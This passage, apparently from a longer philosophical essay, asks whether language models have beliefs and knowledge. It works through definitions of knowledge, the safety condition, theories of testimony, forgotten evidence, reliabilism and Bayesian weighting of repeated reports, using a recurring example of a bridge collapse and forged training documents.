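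The last standard is use, which means that the model has to draw on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher then alters the numbers that seem to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they represent that claim as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Marks and Tegmark intervened in this way and checked whether the model still judged statements correctly, but in 2024 researchers had no comprehensive test of use across different tasks.

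All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets them well enough. Later work gives more support to the view that models have beliefs, though it mostly studies their answers instead of their internal states. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, found that larger models more often gave consistent answers when asked about the same belief in several ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. However, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the probabilities that models represent, and proposes measuring how far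 they depart from it. People don't obey the probability axioms exactly either, yet they have beliefs.

Some people think that no such result could show belief. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because fundamentally all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that a model could have beliefs, so the four standards are needed to judge whether it does.

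It also doesn't address other grounds for denying that a learned system can know anything. Bender and Koller doubt that a system trained only on text can mean anything by its words, and a system whose word "Alden" refers to no place has no beliefs about Alden. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, hold that to believe a proposition is, roughly, to be disposed to reason and act in ways that would be rational if it were true. They think this applies to AI systems, but they grant that current ones may lack the agency of a genuine believer. In that case they would speak of "belief-like states", and they expect the change to matter little to their own project on the ethics of what AI systems believe. It would matter more to E=K, because if knowledge requires belief, a system with only belief-like states has at most something like knowledge, and so at most something like evidence.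 The system might still use the collapse of the bridge to rule out a timetable, but Williamson's argument would not show that it was entitled to do so.

### Definitions of knowledge as tests for a model

Suppose the informed model does believe that the bridge collapsed in 1911. To set out what else it needs in order to know this, *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, each as a condition on a language model M and a proposition p.

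| Definition | M knows p if and only if |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and M believes p in a demanding sense |
| Justified true belief | p is true, M believes p, and M, or its inference to p, is partly interpretable |
| Knowledge as basic | M includes p in its "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief |
| Predictive accuracy | M probably has demanding true belief in p and in the relevant things that follow from it |

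To believe a proposition p in the demanding sense, a model must have high confidence in p compared with the alternatives, believe everything that follows from p, and believe nothing that implies p is false. Most earlier research on what models know used a much weaker standard. It counted a model as knowing a fact if the model filled in a blank correctly, even if it answered "Berlin" to one wording of a question about Germany's capital and "Hamburg" to another.

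For the answer "1911", the demanding definition requires the informed model to believe that the bridge collapsed before 1912 and that there was a bridge at Alden. The model would fail if it wrote "1913" in a history of the line. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for anyone to meet, because every proposition has infinitely many consequences. Even a mathematician who believes the axioms of arithmetic doesn't believe every theorem. The predictive definition is more realistic because it requires only that the model would probably succeed on relevant consequences. If a tester asked twenty questions about the collapse, the informed model might well pass. The deceived model would give the same answers and fail, because in its case the bridge did not fall.

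Justification is harder to test. When asked to justify an answer, the model may cite the minutes of the inquest because they shaped its weights, or because people who answer such questions usually cite something similar. Fierro and colleagues mention other possible justifications, including tracing an answer back to the training data and using the probability given by a well-calibrated model, but they say that nobody has settled which are valid. Tracing would show whether an answer was based on the inquest or on nothing in particular, but would not on its own show whether the record of the inquest was genuine.

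Under the virtue definition, whether a model knows p depends on why it came to believe p. Read strictly, the definition excludes any model whose training rewarded it for predicting text or pleasing evaluators. On a looser reading, it matters only whether the model recalled a fact or guessed. Fierro and colleagues describe a partial test by Biran and colleagues, who discarded facts that a model could get right even without the critical parts of the question. If the informed model answers "1911" when the question leaves out the name of the bridge, it hasn't recalled anything about Alden.

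The definition most relevant to E=K takes knowledge as basic, and Fierro and colleagues attribute it to Williamson. Their version doesn't require p to be true, and they describe his view as making truth relative to the agent. This is not the view behind E=K. If the deceived model had the collapse in its knowledge bank, it would know something false by their definition. Even if the definition required truth, it would be hard to apply, because nobody had identified a separate store of knowledge inside a language model when the paper appeared.

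### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

A third copy of the Alden model, like the deceived one, has only a forger's documents about the bridge. In this model's world, though, the bridge really did collapse in 1911, which the forger didn't know. This lucky model has a true belief, answers consistently and can give the same grounds as the informed model. It still doesn't seem to know when the bridge collapsed, because the forger would have written the same documents if the bridge had stood for another decade.

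Edmund Gettier made cases of this type famous in 1963. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the example of someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14. A popular explanation of why this isn't knowledge is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. A belief is safe if it is true in every possible world (a complete way things might have been) that is close enough to the actual one and in which the subject still holds the belief. The belief about the time isn't safe, because if the person had looked at 8:15, the clock would still have shown 8:14.

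Vandenburgh applies the safety condition to people who rely on a machine's outputs and asks whether they can know that the outputs are correct. His main example is a program that diagnoses Covid from chest X-rays. He draws on work by DeGrave and colleagues, who studied programs trained on Covid-positive images from one source and Covid-negative images from another. A program could do well by using differences between the two collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues paired healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, the program did worse. A correct Covid diagnosis that depends on the background isn't safe, because the program could easily have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient with the same background.

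High accuracy isn't enough to show that a system knows anything. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time without examining anyone. Vandenburgh compares this with a much-discussed legal example in which one company runs 80% of the buses in a city. That figure makes it likely that the company's bus caused a given bus crash, but a court that relied on it alone would not know which company's bus was involved.

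The same condition applies to a model's own beliefs. Suppose a model gives Scotland as the birthplace of an engineer called McAllister, as it does for every McAllister it has read little about. It may usually be right. But it would have given the same answer if this McAllister had been born in Canada, so it doesn't know where he was born even when the answer is correct. Under E=K, his birthplace is therefore not part of its evidence. The model may know that most McAllisters in its training text were Scottish, which would make a Scottish birth probable but not certain. It makes a mistake if it treats that probable conclusion as a known fact and uses it to reject a birth certificate from Ontario.

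An answer can be safe even when the system uses an irrelevant feature to reach it. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that classifies x as 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1, and calculates z = x + 0.3xy. It outputs "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. The value of y affects the calculation but can never make the answer wrong, so the answer is safe. The mere possibility of an attack doesn't rule out knowledge either. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know that the zebras they see are zebras, even though someone could paint a mule to look like one.

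Whether a correct answer counts as knowledge can depend on the system's surroundings. When a program that mistakes SARS for Covid correctly diagnoses Covid, its answer may be safe, meaning it could not easily have been wrong, where SARS is rare but unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients. In a standard philosophical example, a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing barn fronts. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn, although others disagree. Vandenburgh warns that if enough of what people see is fake, generated content could similarly prevent them from gaining knowledge from real news and photographs.

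The reasoning in the barn case has an unwelcome consequence for the informed model, even though all its documents about Alden are honest. Suppose its training text also contained forged archives about fifty other bridges, and the training process absorbed these just as readily. Then the model would not know that the Alden bridge collapsed, and E=K would remove the collapse from its evidence. So the quality of documents about other subjects can affect what a model has as evidence about this one. It is hard to say whether this happens in a given case, because it depends on which possibilities count as close. Vandenburgh shows that a simple numerical measure won't settle this. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels in an X-ray, though it is a small change in the world. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the image matches the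 sick patient's in every pixel, but the situation is very different.

Safety is therefore a demanding condition, but a model can meet it. A model that learned the boiling point of ethanol from thousands of independent measurements could not easily have ended up with a false figure. If it uses that figure across tasks, there is a good case for saying that it knows the boiling point. The case is much weaker for an obscure fact learned from one page.

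### What researchers think, and a separate concept

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 (50.4%) described themselves as philosophers and about 38 (36.2%) as computer scientists. A few said they were both, and about a tenth said they were neither. Respondents rated their agreement with the definitions on a scale, where 4 or 5 counted as agreement.

The groups preferred different definitions, and respondents disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. Fierro and colleagues think this disagreement seems to come from the different definitions. If so, a philosopher and a computer scientist could agree completely about what a model does and still disagree about whether it knows something.

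The groups are too small for a precise estimate of the differences. Even with random sampling, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points for the difference between two proportions near one half. The error could be larger if people with strong views were more likely to reply. The survey is better evidence that "knowledge" needs defining before anyone applies the word to a model than it is of what either profession believes. Even a larger survey could not settle whether models know anything, because counting opinions cannot answer that question or others like it, such as whether knowledge requires safety.

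One response is to stop asking models to meet definitions of knowledge designed for people. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a separate concept of knowledge for language models. A separate concept avoids some arguments about words, such as whether a state without consciousness or agency deserves the name "belief". But for E=K to apply to models, the new concept would need to require both truth and some protection against luck, even if it dropped many other requirements. Without the truth requirement, false claims could count as evidence, as they would with the knowledge bank. Without protection against luck, the lucky model would have the same evidence as the informed one.

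### If models know nothing

Someone who denies that models know anything can still accept E=K. On that view, the people and institutions around the model have the evidence. The historian who read the inquest has evidence about the bridge, and so does the archive, if institutions can know things. The model is more like an instrument that carries information from them to the user, as a thermometer gives a nurse evidence about the temperature without having any itself.

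If an engineer asks the informed model when the bridge collapsed and it answers "1911", she knows that it gave this answer. If Vandenburgh is right, whether she also knows that the bridge collapsed in 1911 depends on whether the answer could easily have been false. He notes that such programs resemble both scientific instruments and human witnesses, but they differ from most instruments in using methods we don't understand well, and from witnesses in that we can't hold them to account for what they say.

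Saying that people hold the evidence, rather than the system, doesn't ensure that any of them has enough of it. The historian knows what the inquest found but has never heard of the model. The developers know how they filtered the text but discarded the addresses of the pages. The engineer sees only the model's answer, which is a year. Perhaps none of them can tell whether that answer came from the inquest or from a forgery.

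On this view, the model has no beliefs, so its rationality no longer depends on whether it can identify where its data came from. The origin of the data still matters for the engineer because it affects whether the answer is safe. It remains an open question whether a safe answer is enough for her to know the date, or whether she, or someone she can rely on, must also be able to find out where the answer came from.

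## Philosophical arguments about testimony: does the origin of a belief matter?

The engineer who reads "1911" on her screen is relying on what other people wrote, and so is the model that gave her the answer. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, which can be written or spoken, and they have long discussed what a listener needs before she may believe something on a speaker's word. Training text is similar enough to testimony that we can apply their theories to it, if we assume that a model can have beliefs.

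Suppose three texts each say that the Alden bridge fell because a flood had washed away the riverbed under one of its piers. The first is an encyclopedia entry whose editors took the explanation from the inquest. The second is an anonymous post on a railway forum, which gives no source. The third is a passage that another language model generated and developers added to the training data. The explanation is true, and a model comes to believe it from only one of these texts. Philosophers of testimony disagree about how much it matters which one.

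On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her, and this invitation is part of what justifies your belief. Nobody who posted on the railway forum was inviting a language model to trust them, so on this view the model is at best an eavesdropper and can't learn from the posts as a listener does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* recounts an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows your friend as well as you do, overhears. Her belief seems just as good as yours. If eavesdroppers can learn from what they hear, a model isn't prevented from learning just because nobody was addressing it.

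### Positive reasons to trust a source

Reductionists, who trace their view back to David Hume, think that our justification for believing testimony reduces to justification from perception, memory and inference. On their view, a listener must have positive reasons, not based on testimony, to think the testimony is reliable. She must also have no undefeated defeater (here, information that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true). Global reductionists require reasons to think that people's reports are generally reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to trust the particular speaker on that occasion.

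Critics say that such reasons are hard to get even for people. I may have to rely on Bill to check what Alice says, and on Carly to check what Bill says. A person can sometimes check directly, for instance by visiting a friend who says he has a new puppy. A model that has only been through pretraining can't do that. It may have read a hundred articles that praise the encyclopedia's accuracy, but those articles are testimony too. On a strict reading, reductionism implies that such a model isn't justified in believing the encyclopedia entry, or almost anything else about the world.

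A reductionist could soften this result by pointing out that agreement between two documents is not testimony, since no document has to report it, and that the best explanation for it may be that both are right. Some reductionists do use this kind of inference, or Bayesian reasoning, to supply the positive reasons they require. But agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the documents are independent, and a false story can also be consistent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models can have more trouble filtering out internally consistent falsehoods than diverse errors. The experiments used one family of formal mathematical texts, so they don't establish that commercial models have this weakness. They do give reductionists grounds to ask why the documents agree before counting their agreement as a reason.

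Young children raise the same difficulty, since a three-year-old has not had time to check whether her parents are reliable. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading local reductionist, has proposed that adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told but children who are still developing do not. We might treat pretraining as a model's childhood and excuse the model in the same way, except that children can test what their parents told them once they grow up. A model can do this only if its developers give it a way to check, such as feedback from a program that runs its code. Even then, feedback on code gives it no reason to trust what anyone says about bridges.

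Local reductionism is easier for a model to satisfy with text in its prompt than with text in its pretraining data. DuVall (2026) explains in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that Fricker wants the listener to form a theory of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, you consider whether she is joking, has lost her mind or is telling the truth. A model could consider similar explanations for a forum post that a user pastes in. Pretraining has no separate step for this, so the model will have weighed such explanations only if doing so helped it predict the text.

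The forum post is close to a standard reductionist example of a source it would be irresponsible to believe: a random blogger on an arbitrary website. The model-written passage is no better unless the new model has an independent record of how often the old one was right. The encyclopedia entry is better than either, but only if the reader has its own reasons to trust encyclopedias.

### A default right to believe

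Anti-reductionists follow Thomas Reid, who thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. They hold that a listener has a right to believe what she is told unless she has a defeater. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle is that a person is entitled to accept any intelligible proposition that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that, on Fred Dretske's account, you can have an entitlement without reflecting on what gives it to you. The notion therefore suits children and animals, and it would suit a model that can't explain why it trusts its sources.

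All three texts are intelligible, and each seems to present the flood as a fact, so at first glance the model is entitled to believe any of them. Critics think this permits gullibility. In one of Lackey's examples, you see aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and says that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt or to trust the notebook, and believing it seems irrational. Some anti-reductionists answer that a listener must also watch for defeaters.

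*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because producing it takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons. A rational source is a sign of truth, because it has capacities like perception and memory that mostly give it true beliefs. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth. An obvious difficulty is that lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar goes against this function, and we may presume that a speaker is not lying unless we have special grounds for suspicion.

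Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument, but he doubts that we can establish it just from the nature of reason. Something can have a function that it usually fails to perform. A rabbit's danger detector may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep the rabbit alive, and very few sperm fertilise an egg. So even if reason's function is to present the truth, speakers might not do so reliably. Whether they do depends on how people actually behave.

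The model-written passage is a harder case for Burge's argument, because its intelligibility is not clearly a sign of a rational source. Most accounts of testimony require that the speaker intend to communicate, and Bell (2026) argues in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. He thinks we should still treat them as if they were human testifiers when that helps us decide how far to rely on them. A defender of the default right could say that the passage makes sense only because rational people wrote the text the model learned from. That explains why the passage is fluent, but it is a weak reason to believe what it says about the bridge, since the same model could write an equally fluent passage blaming the collapse on an overloaded train.

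### Assertion, fiction and parody in one corpus

The main objection to giving a model a default right to believe testimony is that this right seems to presuppose speakers who mostly mean to inform, whereas a web corpus also contains novels, advertisements and parodies. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token in all of these texts.

The Acceptance Principle covers only what someone presents as true, which a novelist does not do with the events of a novel. Graham separates the utterance from the listener's understanding of it. A listener may mistakenly take an utterance as a claim that something is so, for instance when the speaker is joking. She can still be entitled to her belief if her capacity for understanding is working normally and reliably leads to true beliefs in normal conditions. So a model's corpus can include more than sincere assertions, but the model needs a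 capacity that reliably separates assertions from everything else.

Prediction training can encourage such a capacity, because novels and newspapers continue differently and a model that confused them would predict both badly. It doesn't do so when nothing in the text indicates the genre. Without the magazine's title, a deadpan parody from a satirical magazine may read exactly like a news report, and treating the two differently then doesn't improve the model's predictions.

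Fiction can also teach a model things other than false claims. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early language model. One had fiction in its training data, and the other had only Wikipedia. The Wikipedia version was better overall at predicting words in Wikipedia articles, but fiction improved predictions of words like "you" and "could", even in those articles. A model can evidently use novels to learn how people address one another without having to believe that the characters exist. We can't tell from a test of word prediction whether BERT believed anything in the novels.

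The objection that training rewards outputs regardless of whether they are true isn't decisive either, at least for Burge. He says that biological functions in nature have to do with an organism's needs rather than with truth, but he still holds that beliefs have the function of being true, and that capacities for forming beliefs have the function of forming true ones. If a model has beliefs at all, the same reasoning could apply to it, whatever its training rewarded.

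Burge's account of normal conditions causes more trouble. Normal conditions are roughly those in which a capacity took shape. A traveller who wanders into a town of liars has left the conditions in which she learned to understand people, but she keeps her entitlement as long as she has no reason to suspect that anything has changed. A model's capacity took shape in its corpus, so if most of the apparent assertions there are false, the model is unreliable in its own normal conditions and never had an entitlement. The deceived Alden model keeps its entitlement because its forged papers were a small part of an otherwise honest corpus, much as a person might hear one lie from a normally truthful community.

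The objection therefore defeats a general right to believe whatever sentences the corpus contains, but not a narrower right to believe what the model takes people to be asserting, provided that the model can usually recognise assertions and that most of them are true. Advertisements need further care because they are assertions by people with an obvious interest in being believed. That interest is a special reason for doubt, but a model can take it into account only if it recognises the advertisement.

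### Whether the speaker must know

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about what the listener needs. Transmission theorists add that you can come to know something from a speaker's testimony only if she knows it herself. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare a speaker without knowledge to a friend who offers to pay your bar bill but is as broke as you are. Defenders often point to memory, since you can't know something today by remembering it if you never knew it.

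On this view, the model can learn the cause of the collapse from the encyclopedia entry if the contributor knew it. The model can also learn the cause from the forum post if the anonymous author was a railway historian who had read the inquest, but not if he was guessing. He might have written the same words in both cases, and the trained model would then be the same. The passage that another model wrote creates a further problem, because people disagree about whether language models know anything.

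Lackey's best-known case suggests that people can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it herself. A devout creationist teaches at a school that requires her to cover evolution. She studies reliable sources, prepares good notes and teaches her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but Lackey thinks her pupils can still come to know it from her. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* describes the teacher as an unreliable believer whose statements in class are reliable.

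Defenders of transmission reply that the scientists whose work the notes are based on did know, so the pupils' knowledge came from them even though the teacher lacked it. Graham changed the case to avoid this reply. In his version, a creationist teacher who understands the fossil record finds a fossil on a field trip. He tells his pupils that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and he would not easily have said so if it were false. Nobody had known this before, and the teacher doesn't believe it, so his pupils would be the first to know. Burge answers that the knowledge already existed in pieces, since other people knew what fossils of this type indicate.

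Model-written text can resemble either case. If the generating model restated the inquest's findings, it passed on something that people knew. If it worked out the cause itself from old river levels and drawings of the piers, the case is closer to the fossil, and a model trained on the passage might be the first to know why the bridge fell. Whether it knows depends on whether the generating model, like the teacher, would not easily have written the explanation if it were false. Even if speakers can pass on knowledge they lack, the trained model doesn't gain knowledge from a generating model that writes confident explanations of every accident, whether or not it has the relevant records.

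Another reply is that the pupils treat what the teacher says as a sign of the truth, as one might predict rain from an animal's behaviour, rather than relying on his word. Lackey and Graham respond that we can imagine an exact psychological duplicate of one of these pupils, but with a teacher who believes what he says. If the duplicate is relying on the teacher's word, so is the original pupil. The response works especially well for training, because a passage changes the weights in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, if the words and the rest of the training are the same. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, similarly proposes classifying the beliefs people get from conversational AI by whether they take its output at face value, rather than by what kind of thing the AI is.

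Some defenders adopt a weaker principle, that the chain of sources must contain either the knowledge or the materials for it. Lackey challenges even this with the case of Bertha. A brain injury and an operation have left Bertha mistaking deer for horses and lying about what she sees, so when she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it was a deer. Her reports are reliable because the errors cancel out, and Lackey thinks her listeners can learn from them. A model might also produce correct sentences from internal states that misrepresent the subject. If Lackey is right, another model could still learn from those sentences.

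A listener may also fail to gain a speaker's knowledge because of how the listener forms beliefs. Bill trusts Sue so completely that he would believe her whatever the evidence against her. When she truthfully tells him that she saw an orca, he believes it, but Lackey argues that he doesn't know it. A training process that stored any frequently repeated claim, however much other text contradicted it, would resemble Bill. On Lackey's view, the resulting model would not know why the bridge fell, even if it got the cause from an encyclopedia whose editors knew. Philosophers still disagree, and Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, return to whether a speaker's knowledge is necessary or sufficient for the listener's.

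| Theory | Encyclopedia entry | Anonymous forum post | Passage by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Justified if the reader has non-testimonial reasons to trust it | Not justified | Not justified without an independent record of accuracy |
| Default right | Entitled | Entitled unless there are signs of unreliability | Doubtful, if the right depends on a rational source |
| Transmission | Can give knowledge if the contributor knew | Can give knowledge if the author knew | Can give knowledge if the model knew, or perhaps if someone earlier did |
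| Lackey | Can give knowledge if the statement is reliable | Can give knowledge if the statement is reliable | Can give knowledge if the statement is reliable |

Under Lackey's own theory, the listener also needs enough positive reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational. For a model with no such reasons, her verdicts would be closer to the reductionist's than the table suggests.

### Forgotten evidence

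A model usually can't identify which text taught it about the flood. People often can't name their sources either, and philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence. Suppose Anna read in a good encyclopedia, years ago, that octopuses have three hearts. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and can't offer an argument for it. Most of us would say she knows it. If she needed to be able to produce evidence now for every belief she kept, she would have to give up this one and most of what she learned at school.

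Burge's theory explains why Anna's belief can stay justified. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) describes him as holding that some processes of memory and communication preserve beliefs without adding anything to their justification. If Anna's belief was justified when she formed it, memory preserves that justification. The belief doesn't need the encyclopedia as a premise, so forgetting the encyclopedia doesn't make it less justified. The verdict is similar, for a different reason, in Weatherson's example of Jaidyn, who keeps what he learned from a history book after forgetting the book.

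Suppose Anna's brother Ben got the same belief from a tabloid that makes up most of its animal stories, and he too has forgotten where he got it. Anna and Ben are equally confident, and neither can say anything in the belief's defence. If origin determines whether a belief is justified, hers is justified and his isn't, although neither could find this out by reflection. Many philosophers reject this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection about two sources of traffic news, Rebecca, who is reliable, and Umar, who is not. If you have no reason to prefer either, it seems odd that you would be justified in believing only Rebecca.

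These philosophers can say instead that Anna and Ben are both justified by their current evidence, since each seems to remember that octopuses have three hearts and knows that such apparent memories are usually right. But this allows forgetting to improve a belief. Ben had a good reason to doubt the story while he remembered the tabloid, but he loses that reason and becomes justified once he forgets it. By the same reasoning, developers could improve a model's beliefs by deleting the names of unreliable websites from its training data.

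The comparison with human memory also has limits. Anna could judge the encyclopedia when she read it, and her memory preserved a belief that had passed this test. Developers often remove the name of the source before the model processes the text, so the model may have had little to judge by. The developers did some of the judging for it by filtering the text. Whether this helps justify the model's beliefs depends on which facts count. Individualists think only facts about the listener bear on whether her belief is justified, while anti-individualists also count facts about speakers and sometimes about the surrounding community. An anti-individualist could count careful filtering in the model's favour even though the model has no information about it.

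Anna also has a reason to trust her memory in general, because she tests it all the time. She remembers leaving her keys on the table, looks, and finds them there. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes past from present correction. Training can preserve the effects of corrections that people made before they wrote the text. Once the weights are fixed, though, discovering a new error can't change the model's answer unless the model has a live source of information, such as a search tool or a sensor. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." When a calibrated instrument produces it, later checks can expose a mistake. A model that has only text may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, and then no such check is involved.

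A model can therefore have a right to a belief whose source it has lost, if someone or something screened the source before its label was lost. Without such screening, comparing the model to a person who has forgotten a source does little to support the model's belief, because memory can only preserve a right that already existed.

### When a belief's origin counts against it

Learning where a belief came from can remove the justification for holding it, even when the belief is true. In another of Lackey's cases, a neurosurgeon tells Millicent that an implant is causing her to see things that aren't there. He is wrong, and her eyesight is fine. She has good reason to believe him, but she ignores the warning, sees a badger and believes that a badger is there. Lackey holds that Millicent doesn't know this, even though she is right, because the warning is a defeater that she has no answer to.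 It gives her reason to think that she would seem to see a badger whether or not one was there.

The same test applies to a model that learns the source of a belief. If it learns that the flood story came from a parody, it needs other grounds to believe the story. The story could still be true, since parodists often include true details. If it learns that the source was the forum post, it should become less confident to the extent that it had treated the claim as better supported than an anonymous remark. If it learns that the source was the encyclopedia, it has no reason to give up the belief and may have a reason to strengthen it.

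Information counts against a belief if it shows that the belief's sources could easily have said the same thing had the belief been false. The more general discovery that the model would have believed something else if trained on different text is not in itself a defeater, because this is true even of a safe belief, such as the model's belief about the boiling point of ethanol.

Most models can learn from their training or their prompt that nobody checked most of the text they were trained on. One could argue that this defeats every belief they have, because all their beliefs came from that text and they have no independent way to decide which parts of it to trust. But a model that learned about its training from the same text would also have to doubt that the text was unchecked. The worry remains, because a set of beliefs that undermines itself is flawed, but the model can't rationally keep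 the belief that its training text was unchecked while rejecting all the others.

General information about the origin of a model's beliefs can give it reason to doubt each of them, even if it singles none out. The opposite argument, that such information defeats nothing because it applies equally to every belief, is therefore also wrong. Suppose a model is 99% confident about the date of each accident in a long list. It then learns that 5% of the dates came from forged archives, which give the right date only one time in ten, but not which dates these are. Its confidence in each date should be 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.95. If the forged share were 60%, its confidence should be 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.1, or about 0.46, and it should not believe any of the dates on this basis.

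Knowing that text is unchecked is much less informative than knowing that 5% of it is forged, because unchecked text can be accurate. How much doubt it should raise depends on the subject. Elizabeth Fricker objected to global reductionism on the grounds that testimony is not one uniform source, since people are far more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. Reynolds gives a reason to expect such differences in training text. In everyday matters, mistakes have consequences, and perception, action and other people's reports have corrected one another for a long time. For remote historical facts, the consequences of an error are delayed or spread thinly, and there are fewer ways to correct it. So the fact that its training text was unchecked gives a model little reason to doubt that ice floats, but good reason to be cautious about why a minor railway bridge fell in 1911.

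### Document, corpus or training run

Reliabilists would avoid much of this argument. They hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say anything about that process. For testimony, the process includes how the speaker comes to say something and may include how the listener comes to believe it. On this view, the model's belief about the flood is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the model doesn't remember the source.

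It is hard to say which process produced a belief, because any belief results from many processes at once, some described broadly and some narrowly, and they can differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose justification requires a process that is at least 80% reliable, and consider the model that learned about the flood from the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia is right about accidents 98% of the time, while 70% of the apparent claims in the corpus are true. The training run produced beliefs that are true 90% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time when they are about obscure accidents. The model's belief is justified if the process is learning from this encyclopedia or undergoing this training run, and unjustified if it is learning from this corpus or learning about obscure accidents in this run.

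Choosing the document has the clear advantage of taking into account how its author came to write it. A case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg shows why this matters. Wilma believes her reliable friend Fred when he says that Barney is at a conference. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he invents the story for his own purposes, and it happens to be true. Wilma's thinking is the same in both, but she seems to know only in the first, so the process that matters must include how Fred came to say it. But the document can't be the whole process, because a training method that treated parodies and encyclopedias alike could produce an unreliable set of beliefs from reliable documents. Often there is also no single document to assess, since thousands of texts may each have moved the weights a little.

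Judging reliability by the whole corpus is too broad, since it would give the same rating to the boiling point of ethanol and to gossip about an actor. The corpus's overall accuracy also doesn't show how its errors relate to one another. The experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* suggest that models filter out scattered errors more easily than consistent ones. If so, two corpora with the same proportion of false statements could produce models of very different reliability.

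Assessing the whole training run takes this into account, because it examines the resulting beliefs, but it too gives every belief the same rating. Describing the process more narrowly helps up to a point. But if we describe it as learning one claim from one text in one run, the process has happened only once. It is then perfectly reliable if the belief is true and completely unreliable if it is false, so every lucky guess would count as justified.

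The process may continue after the run. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests that when a model answers immediately, it usually gives an answer because human texts such as Wikipedia gave it, not because it has weighed the evidence. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the steps probably influence the answer. If a model recalls that the bridge fell because of a flood, the reliability of its sources matters most. If it works out the cause from river levels and the depth of the piers, the reliability of its reasoning matters as well, so the two answers may deserve different assessments even though they come from the same weights.

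A description of intermediate breadth seems best, one that specifies the subject of the claims, the type of source and the method of training. It distinguishes the ethanol case from the Alden case without reducing reliability to the truth of a single belief. Researchers could estimate reliability by testing a model on many claims of the same type whose truth they can check independently. Choosing the type still takes some judgement, and the estimate requires information about sources that the model usually lacks. A reliabilist can accept that the model is justified without this information. But a model deciding how confidently to tell an engineer why the bridge fell can use a reliability figure only if it can identify which type its belief belongs to.

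## Formal models of learning from text: recording who said what

### One report, ten reports and ten copies

A model's confidence in its answer to the engineer should depend on how reliable its sources are and how many separate sources it has. A short calculation shows how much each matters.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9. A source asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, and Bayes' rule gives the following results.

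| What the system takes as its evidence | Factor applied to the odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 | 0.31 |
| Two independent reports | 16 | 0.64 |
| Ten independent reports | 1,048,576 | over 0.9999 |
| One report and nine copies of it | 4 | 0.31 |
| The claim itself, entered as a fact | none needed | 1 |

The nine copies add no evidence because their writers would have repeated the first report whether or not it was right. Provenance determines how much weight a report deserves, as the comparison of a careful speaker with a habitual joker showed, and also how many independent reports there are. Entering the claim as a fact ignores both, and the mistake is permanent because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can lower a probability of 1.

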